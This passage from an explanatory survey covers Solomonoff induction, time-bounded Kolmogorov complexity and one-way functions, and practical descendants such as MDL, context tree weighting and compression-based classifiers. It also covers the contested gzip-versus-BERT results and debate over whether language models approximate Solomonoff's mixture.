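Practical machine learning doesn't contradict this result because, as Goldberg and colleagues explain, the theorem concerns learners that work for every rule a reasonably small circuit can compute. The learning algorithms in use have no such guarantee, and nobody knows a way to break standard cryptography with them. Labels in ordinary tasks, such as the letters in scanned handwriting, were not designed to hide their rule, but an adversary who picks the labels can use a pseudorandom function as easily as any other rule. As described earlier, cryptography also makes some robust learning tasks intractable.

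### How hard is time-bounded complexity?

A fast algorithm for computing K^t(x) could break these functions. Pseudorandom generators, which exist exactly when one-way functions do, stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator stretches 128 bits into 1,000. A program containing the seed and the generator can produce the output quickly, so the output's time-bounded complexity is at most 128 bits plus a constant. Nearly all truly random 1,000-bit strings have a complexity close to 1,000, so computing K^t would distinguish them from the generator's output.

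This argument rules out only an algorithm that is right about every string. The generator has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^1000 strings, so an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about almost every string. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a small fraction of random strings, and that fraction shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the length. The result holds for every polynomial time limit slightly longer than the string.

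Liu and Pass show that one-way functions make K^t hard on average by using a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. The generator's outputs are so common that an algorithm can't be wrong about most of them and still be right about nearly all strings.

For the other direction, they build a one-way function from K^t. The function takes a number ℓ and a long string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the program's output. Reversing the function means finding an ℓ-bit program for a given output. Anyone who could usually do that could compute K^t for most strings by trying each ℓ in increasing order until the reversal succeeded. So if K^t is hard to compute on average, the function must be hard to reverse.

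For most strings, however, K^t is easy to approximate. An algorithm that always outputs "1,000" for a string of 1,000 bits is off by more than about ten bits for only around one string in a thousand, because so few strings are compressible. Liu and Pass show that doing even slightly better than this trivial method would break one-way functions. The hard part is finding the rare strings that have a hidden pattern, which are the ones a learner needs to find.

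Some useful properties of K also fail under a time limit. One is symmetry of information, which means that describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas showed in 1993 that this fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist, according to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024). For instance, we can quickly multiply two primes, but we can recover them from their product only if we have time to factor it. Proofs about Solomonoff induction often split a long description into steps that each use the earlier strings, so they don't automatically work with a time limit.

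### Learning in a world without cryptography

If one-way functions don't exist, a time-bounded form of Solomonoff induction becomes feasible to compute. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested this in 1990 but gave few details. Hirahara and Nanashima worked out the details in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions don't exist, which rules out most cryptography.

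They consider data from an efficient process with a hidden starting state of s bits, such as a secret key. In Pessiland, a polynomial-time learner that knows nothing about the process can predict it after a number of observations proportional to

s / (ε²δ).

Here ε is the permitted error in the predicted probabilities, and δ is the permitted chance of missing that target. For a 128-bit state with both set to 0.1, the bound is 128,000 observations, times a constant. Solomonoff induction with unlimited time has a bound of the same form. The converse also holds, because a learner this general would break every one-way function.

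This learner's guarantee holds on average over the hidden states. In their later paper, Hirahara and Nanashima make the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity for every string to within a small error. The learner then works for every source that a randomised program of s bits can generate within the time limit. It predicts nearly all positions accurately, in time polynomial in that limit.

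The known method for continuing a string takes time exponential in the string's computational depth, which is roughly how much shorter its best description becomes when we remove the time limit. A long history can have a depth proportional to s. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore divide the history into blocks, and the learner only has to continue the current one. Every program can read the finished blocks without counting them toward its length. Most blocks add very little depth, so most predictions take a manageable amount of time.

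The number of observations is still large. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the general bound contains a factor of 10^11 for each bit of the source's program. If the sequence's length is known in advance, the factor falls to about 1,000, but the running time is then the time limit raised to a power proportional to 1/δ.

Hirahara and Nanashima also describe a family of polynomial-time algorithms that needs no unproven assumption. If any efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to a fixed accuracy, some member of the family can too. This is a close practical substitute for universal induction's guarantee, but it covers only efficient predictors instead of all computable ones. If one-way functions exist, the family fails on labels made with a secret key, as does every other efficient algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the method may be too slow to use.

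Nobody knows whether efficient estimates of time-bounded complexity would also make other hard problems easy. Goldberg and colleagues list this as a central open question about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Nanashima and Hirahara (2026) report a related result, that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to approximate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest rule that fits imperfect labels. If their proof is right, even estimating how simple a good rule could be is as hard, in this sense, as the typical problems in NP.

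### The comparison with chess

Researchers disagree about whether the theory is useless as a guide because of the computation it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, defends it in *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue* by comparing it to the history of computer chess. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. He then described how to play with a limited search and a rough way of scoring positions. A computer beat the world champion in 1997.

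Nobody could run the perfect chess player, but Yudkowsky thinks that describing it cleared up a confusion. Shannon understood what sort of work a chess machine would have to do, which Poe had not. Solomonoff similarly stated what it would mean to find the best explanation of any data, which gave later researchers something to approximate. According to the dialogue, however, Solomonoff's method "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is".

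Critics of the comparison think this concession is decisive. Shannon's perfect player is an enormous but finite computation, while M is uncomputable. More importantly, a chess program that looks only a few moves ahead can still beat some beginners. If we limit Solomonoff induction to programs short enough to run, it does almost nothing useful. If we raise the limit enough to include interesting rules, a computer made from the whole observable universe couldn't finish the search. Another objection is that a brute-force solution may have nothing in common with a practical one. We can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is correct, but no good sorting method works that way.

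The computing requirements in this section mostly support the critics. A machine a trillion trillion times as fast as the one in the table would extend the search by only about 80 bits. Chess programmers also had alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, so the program finds the same move with much less work. If one-way functions exist, no comparable shortcut works for predicting every rule that is short and quick to compute. A partial search may not improve predictions either. After trying half of the 128-bit keys, a learner has an even chance of having found the right one, but if it hasn't, its predictions are still no better than coin tosses.

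But a classifier doesn't have to learn every short rule, just as chess programs never had to play perfectly. Yudkowsky's comparison is more convincing as a claim about knowing what to aim for. The halving argument, for example, applies to any list of rules, including one short enough to run. Someone then has to choose the rules on the list, and neither Solomonoff's theory nor a faster computer determines which ones to include.

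## Which practical methods descend from the theory, and how well do they work?

Solomonoff induction considers every program as a hypothesis, and most practical methods related to it consider far fewer. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that several established principles of inference are computable approximations to Solomonoff's method. These include minimum description length (MDL), which picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data, and maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable. They report that some experts find these connections obvious and others deny them.

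A method can use Solomonoff's formula without having its guarantees. The claim that practical methods descend from the theory is therefore more convincing for some methods than for others.

### Minimum description length

MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed, picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with H's help. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of H is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it gives to the data. Taking −log₂ turns this product into a sum, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum.

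With Solomonoff's prior of 2^(−K(H)), the first term is K(H), which no algorithm can compute for every hypothesis. MDL replaces K(H) with the length of H in a chosen code. If every hypothesis has the same length in this code, only the second term matters, and MDL becomes maximum likelihood.

Suppose three rules classify 1,000 emails as spam or legitimate. The table uses invented code lengths and error counts, and omits the few bits needed to state each rule's number of errors.

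| Rule | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits to list the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 717 | 767 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 282 | 482 |
| C | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

MDL picks rule B. Rule C makes no errors, but it is so long that it may just list the exceptions. With 100,000 emails and the same error rates, rule B would need about 29,000 bits in total and rule C would still need 5,000, so MDL would pick C.

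A short description doesn't make a hypothesis true. Li and Vitányi retell a story about a girl who eats her first bananas on a train. The train enters a tunnel at her first bite, leaves it at the second, enters another at the third, and so on. She concludes that odd bites make you blind and even bites cure you. Her rule is short and fits all her data, and only a bite taken somewhere else would refute it.

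MDL also gives up voting, because it uses only the best hypothesis. If the labels contain no errors and we consider only rules that fit them perfectly, MDL goes through the rules in order of length, like learning by enumeration. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rules of 20 bits, each of which labels a different input 1 and all the others 0. The true rule labels every input 0 and takes 21 bits. An adversary can always present the one input that the learner's current rule labels 1. Each mistake eliminates only that rule, so the MDL learner makes 1,000 mistakes before it reaches the true one. A weighted vote over the same rules makes only one mistake, on the last input.

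Li and Vitányi are right that MDL follows from Solomonoff's formula, but MDL loses the bound of K(f) mistakes even when the true rule is on the list. Its advantage is that the learner has to run only one rule to make a prediction. The learner still has to find the shortest description, which can be as hard as the searches described earlier unless the code is simple.

Neural networks make L(H) hard to measure. Writing down a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 2 GB, although the network may have a much shorter description. *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* (Barth and von Petersenn, 2025) combines ideas from the theory with pruning, which shortens the description by removing weights. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large pretrained networks compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression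 programs once we count the size of the network. A smaller network doesn't necessarily help, because it predicts less accurately.

Another option is to train the network while it compresses. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) describes a program called NNCP that does this. The decompressor can repeat the training as it recovers the data, so the compressed file doesn't have to contain the trained weights.

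### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, published by Frans Willems and colleagues in 1995, retains Solomonoff induction's averaging over hypotheses. It averages over a huge number of them exactly and very quickly because they share most of their parts.

The hypotheses are Markov models, which predict the next bit from the bits just before it, and the number of earlier bits they use can vary. For example, a model might assign probability 0.8 to another 1 after a 1, but after a 0 its prediction might also depend on the bit before that. We can draw such a model as a tree of questions about the preceding bits, with a probability at each leaf.

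The method learns the probability at a leaf by counting. If a leaf has seen a zeros and b ones so far, it gives the next bit a probability of being 1 of

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator adds ½ to the counts of ones and zeros, then uses the resulting fraction of ones as the probability that the next bit is a one. After three ones and one zero, this is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Over n bits, its total log loss is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than that of the best fixed probability, even if we choose that probability after seeing the data.

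The learner doesn't know which tree is right, so at each point in the largest permitted tree it gives equal weight to stopping there and to asking another question. Let P(s) be the probability that the mixture gives to all the bits that followed the context s, and let KT(s) be the probability that the estimator gives to them. Then

P(s) = ½ · KT(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the same context with one more bit of the past. At the maximum depth, P(s) is just KT(s). A new bit changes these numbers only along one path, so a tree of depth 24 needs 25 updates per bit. The number of trees in the mixture has almost three million digits.

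The regret guarantee works like the one for M. Each choice between stopping and asking costs one bit, so a tree with L leaves costs at most 2L − 1 bits. Adding the estimator's loss at each leaf gives a total regret of at most

2L − 1 + L + (L/2) · log₂(n/L)

for any sequence of at least L bits. For a tree with four leaves, this is about 34 bits after 10,000 bits of data and 47 after a million. The bound grows slowly with the length of the sequence, unlike M's regret against a single fixed predictor, because the competitor may choose its leaf probabilities with hindsight. It holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses after studying the learner.

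The same calculation can classify inputs if the tree branches on a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether an email contains a link, instead of on the preceding bits. The mixture then predicts only the labels. If some tree with four leaves labels all of 10,000 emails correctly, that tree has no loss, so the learner's total loss is at most about 34 bits. A learner that picks the more probable label loses at least one bit for every mistake, so it makes at most 33 mistakes, no matter who picks the emails.

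Of the methods in this section, context tree weighting gives the most support to Li and Vitányi's thesis. It keeps the mixture and the guarantee for every sequence and replaces only the set of programs, though that change is drastic. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that the method is universal only for Markov sources, not for all computable ones. It therefore can't learn the digits of π. As a classifier, it can't learn a rule that depends on a feature left out of the questions.

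### Compression as a measure of similarity

We can also classify files with an ordinary compression program and no explicit list of hypotheses. The method relies on similar files compressing better together than apart.

The theoretical measure is the normalised information distance, which the discussion of altered inputs used to compare two classifiers. It depends on K(y | x), which is roughly K(xy) − K(x), the extra bits needed to describe both strings instead of only x. If we replace K with C, the size of a compressed file, we get the normalised compression distance (NCD):

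NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The result is close to 0 for nearly identical files and close to 1 for unrelated ones. In a toy example from Hurwitz and colleagues, the strings "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. A third string, "abcefg", compresses to 5 bytes alone and 8 bytes together with "ababa", so the distance between those two is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.8.

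A nearest-neighbour classifier can use these distances to find the training examples closest to a new input, then give the input their most common label. Alternatively, we can build one compression model for each class and choose the class whose model needs the fewest extra bits to encode the new input. Hurwitz and colleagues relate the second approach to MDL and prove that if all the training examples or models have the same compressed size, both approaches rank them identically.

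The ideal distance captures any resemblance that a program could find, while the practical version captures only those that its compressor can find. The compression program gzip, for example, normally looks back only 32 KB for repeated passages. If we join two identical 40 KB files, gzip can't use the first copy to shorten the second, so the distance between them is about 1, as if they were unrelated.

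Compressed sizes can also far exceed the true complexity, even for ordinary text. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip reduces 1 GB of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, while the best program on a public benchmark in September 2026 reduced it to about 97 MB. Both figures include the size of the program. gzip therefore overestimates the complexity of this text by a factor of at least 3.3.

*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) uses language models as compressors. A language model gives probabilities to the next piece of text, and arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a compressed file. Better compression did not reliably produce better classification, even though a better compressor's estimates are closer to K. Hurwitz and colleagues say that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results with NCD.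 They think this is probably because two unrelated documents joined together look unlike anything in the model's training data.

This is a problem for the idea that these classifiers work because they approximate Kolmogorov complexity. The distance depends on small differences between compressed sizes, and a compressor can greatly reduce all the sizes without getting those differences right.

### The gzip classifier

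*Less is More* (2022) combines gzip, NCD and nearest neighbours in a text classifier that has no parameters to train and takes about fifteen lines of Python. The work attracted wide attention when Zhiying Jiang and colleagues published it at a conference in 2023, because they reported that the classifier sometimes beat BERT, a well-known neural language model, especially with few training examples.

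Ken Schutte, a programmer who tried to reproduce the results, then found a problem in how the code calculated accuracy. Sinai (2023) explains that the classifier used the two nearest neighbours, which often had different labels. When they tied in this way, the code counted the prediction as correct if either label was right.

Suppose there are 1,000 test documents. In 700 cases the neighbours agree, and they are right 650 times. In the other 300 they disagree, and one of them is right 200 times. The original scoring counts all 200 as correct, for a total of 850, or 85%. A classifier that broke ties at random would get half of those 200 right on average, for a total of 750, or 75%.

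Jiang defended the figures as an upper bound and said the paper had documented the choice. The same scoring applied to the other nearest-neighbour methods in the paper, so the comparisons among them were fairly even. But BERT gives only one answer, so it gained nothing from the scoring and the comparison with it was misleading.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the results and added two simple alternatives. One measures the distance between documents by the share of words they have in common. The other trains a linear classifier on word counts, with less weight on words that appear in many documents. These are the average accuracies on seven datasets:

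| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| gzip, two neighbours, original scoring | 82.0% |
| gzip, two neighbours, random tie-breaking | 73.0% |
| gzip, one neighbour | 75.4% |
| Shared words, one neighbour | 76.5% |
| Trained word counts | 87.8% |
| BERT | 88.1% |

Gzip seemed to beat BERT on news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili under the original scoring, but BERT was ahead on all seven datasets when the scoring was fair. Opitz left an eighth dataset out of the average because its training and test data appeared to be identical.

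With five training examples per class, gzip beat BERT on Kinyarwanda news, by 34% to 24%, and on Swahili news, by 43% to 40%. But the classifier trained on word counts reached 46% on Kinyarwanda and 64% on Swahili. gzip was also slow. On one large dataset with 100 examples per class, it took almost 16 hours to process the test documents, while the shared-words method took about five minutes and was more accurate.

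Some comparisons have been more favorable to gzip. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) describes an earlier study by Delany and Bridge in which a gzip distance was more accurate than distances based on word counts. In their 2026 experiments, Hurwitz and colleagues found compression-based methods competitive with conventional ones, and much better on malware. They also found that changing the design of a compression-based classifier could raise its accuracy by up to 62 percentage points, so we can't conclude much about such classifiers in general from results with one compressor and one distance.

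These methods may work well on malware because a compressor can treat any file as a string of bytes. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, it is hard to extract useful features from executable files with deep learning. Malware that reuses code also shares long passages with earlier samples, and this is the kind of repetition that compressors exploit.

### Filters under attack

People who write spam and malware want the classifier to fail, so a filter's accuracy on old files can overstate how well it will work in use. Attackers can exploit the way compression-based filters add up bits.

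Suppose a filter has one compression model for spam and another for legitimate email. A spam message takes 2,000 bits under the spam model and 3,000 under the legitimate one, so the filter classifies it as spam. The sender then adds a passage of ordinary correspondence that takes 4,000 bits under the spam model and 2,500 under the legitimate one. If neither part affects how well the other compresses, the totals are 6,000 and 5,500 bits, so the filter now classifies the message as legitimate even though the original text hasn't changed.

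A filter could counter this by scoring each part of a message separately, since the advertisement on its own still takes fewer bits under the spam model. The sender could respond by mixing the two kinds of text more finely. Putting more than 32 KB of other material between matching passages may be enough to defeat a distance based on gzip.

Compression has an advantage against small disguises, such as a spammer's misspelled words. A filter that counts whole words has no data on a new misspelling, but a compressor can still match the unchanged letters on either side of the change and the rest of the sentence.

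The weakness to padding comes from modelling the inputs. Each class model is scored on how well it predicts the whole message, so a sender can change the score by adding text that has nothing to do with the true label. M has a similar problem when it reads inputs and labels as one sequence. Context tree weighting over features predicts only the labels. Padding can't make it exceed its mistake bound as long as some small tree still labels the padded messages correctly and the filter learns the true labels afterwards. If the padding changes the features so that no small tree can label the messages correctly, the bound becomes much weaker. Simple compression-based classifiers have no such bound.

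### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to predict as M would. They used a time-limited version of M because a computer can sample from it by running random programs and recording the output.

Suppose the computer generates a very large number of outputs this way, and 70% of those that begin with a string x continue with a 1. The mixture's normalised prediction of a 1 after x is then 0.7. A network that minimises its average logarithmic loss on these outputs has to learn the same probability, so it learns to imitate the mixture without running any programs when it predicts.

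The experiments used a programming language with seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and output up to 256 symbols. Random programs rarely do anything interesting, so the researchers changed how they sampled programs, which made interesting ones 137 times as common. They prove that the mixture remains universal in the limit as long as every program can still occur. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

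It's hard to tell how close the networks came to the mixture, because nobody can calculate the mixture's predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead compared the networks' loss with a limit based on the program that produced each sequence, after removing instructions that obviously did nothing. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit. But the mixture also adds the weights of every other program with the same output, so its loss could be far lower than the limit. The networks lost more on sequences from longer programs, as the theory predicts.

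In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched these predictions almost exactly on sequences of 256 bits. The largest LSTM, an older type of network, came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed while the LSTMs still did fairly well.

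This result shows that training can produce a good imitation of a Bayesian mixture, at least when the mixture is simple enough to check. But the transformer failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on, while the guarantee for context tree weighting holds at every length.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on random programs could do other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks have M's universality.

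### Small average errors and large individual ones

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the guarantee still holds when a network only approximates the mixture. Let η be the network's expected total loss minus the mixture's, in bits, on data drawn from the mixture. Let w be the mixture's starting weight on the process that actually generates the data.

If we average over all processes according to their weights, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 · η. For a single process, it can be much worse. The bound on the network's total error is then

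1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a 20-bit process and η = 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.007. But the bound for the individual process is about 11,500, compared with about 14 for the exact mixture.

Li and Teng show that errors this large can occur. They take the exact mixture and a history to which it assigns probability 2^-20, then replace the next 10,000 or so predictions after that history with 50/50 predictions. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but under the mixture only about one sequence in a million begins with that history, so the expected loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. If the true process always produces that history, however, all of those predictions are wrong by a wide margin, and the total squared error is at least 5,000. For the universal mixture, infinitely many processes allow errors of this order.

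A low average loss is weak evidence that a trained approximation will resist an adversary. If an adversary can find a process on which the network predicts badly, it can use that process every time, regardless of that process's weight.

Training on the cases that matter can help. Suppose a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data. Averaged over that family, the excess error is at most proportional to

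log₂(1/λ) + η/λ.

If the family makes up a tenth of the data, η is multiplied by 10 rather than by a million or more. This protects only against tasks that somebody thought to include, and only on average within the family.

The results come from an October 2026 preprint. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

### Do language models approximate M?

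Large language models are also trained to minimise logarithmic loss on a wide variety of data. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that minimising this loss only makes a model match the data it receives, and that the loss doesn't itself favour short programs. They also note that a later version of the opposing argument explicitly assumes that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's, which is the point in dispute.

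The theoretical argument is consistent with the random-program experiments, in which networks learned to imitate M because their training data came from random programs. Human-written text comes from a different distribution, so the same training leads to different predictions. A language model may still learn many of the patterns that short programs produce, but training on the loss alone doesn't guarantee it.

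Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on predicting the next digit in sequences from a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models' loss with that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which only counts how often each digit has occurred. A mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.1 has a loss at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, higher than the estimator's.

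No model stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the estimator, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the excess loss of the three best models levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, while that of others kept growing.

The limit of 3.32 bits is a demanding test because the theory doesn't require the estimator to have a weight of 0.1. If its program takes 30 bits on some universal machine, M itself could lose up to about 30 bits more than the estimator. The three models that levelled off behaved like mixtures that give the estimator a smaller weight, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. The models that kept falling further behind the estimator are better evidence against the claim, since a mixture containing the estimator has a fixed limit on its regret. But 256 digits are too few to show that the gap would keep growing.

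### Networks that prefer simple functions

A network could also favour simple rules because of how it is built, before any training. The 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues found such a preference in networks with random weights. According to Sterkenburg, the probability of a function f followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is the study's Lempel–Ziv estimate of complexity. The match depended little on the distribution of the random weights.

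The preference for simple functions is strong compared with choosing functions uniformly. There are 2^128 ways to label all the seven-bit strings with 0 or 1, so a uniform choice would produce the rule that labels everything 0 with probability 2^(−128). Under a prior that follows 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a function's estimated complexity in bits, a function with a complexity of ten bits would appear about once in a thousand tries.

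But this prior covers only functions that a particular network can compute, and its measure of simplicity misses patterns that Lempel–Ziv compression can't find. Sampling random weights also describes the network before training, and the training method may add a bias of its own. The finding may help explain why networks generalise well on data with simple patterns. It doesn't give a mistake bound for them, because an adversary can choose a rule that is complex for the network even if a short program computes it.

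Other researchers look for simplicity after training. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the widely held hypothesis that training makes a network's weights more structured and so easier to compress. It measures this structure with a computable estimate of complexity. Like a compressor, any such estimate can miss a short description that its method does not cover.

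### Asking a model to write the program

Language models can also search for short programs directly. In the KoLMogorov Test, a 2025 benchmark, a model receives a data sequence and must write a short program that outputs it. The score depends on whether the program is correct and how much it compresses the data.

The model guesses programs instead of searching through all of them. A model that recognises the digits of π, for example, could immediately write a short program that generates them. But the model is not guaranteed to recognise a pattern, and an adversary who labels inputs with a secret key would defeat it as easily as they would any other efficient learner.

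However, the results are easy to check by running the program and comparing its output with the data. The designers also argue that models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers, since their training data contains few pairs of sequences and programs. The length of each correct program gives an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of its sequence, but a failed attempt gives no bound.
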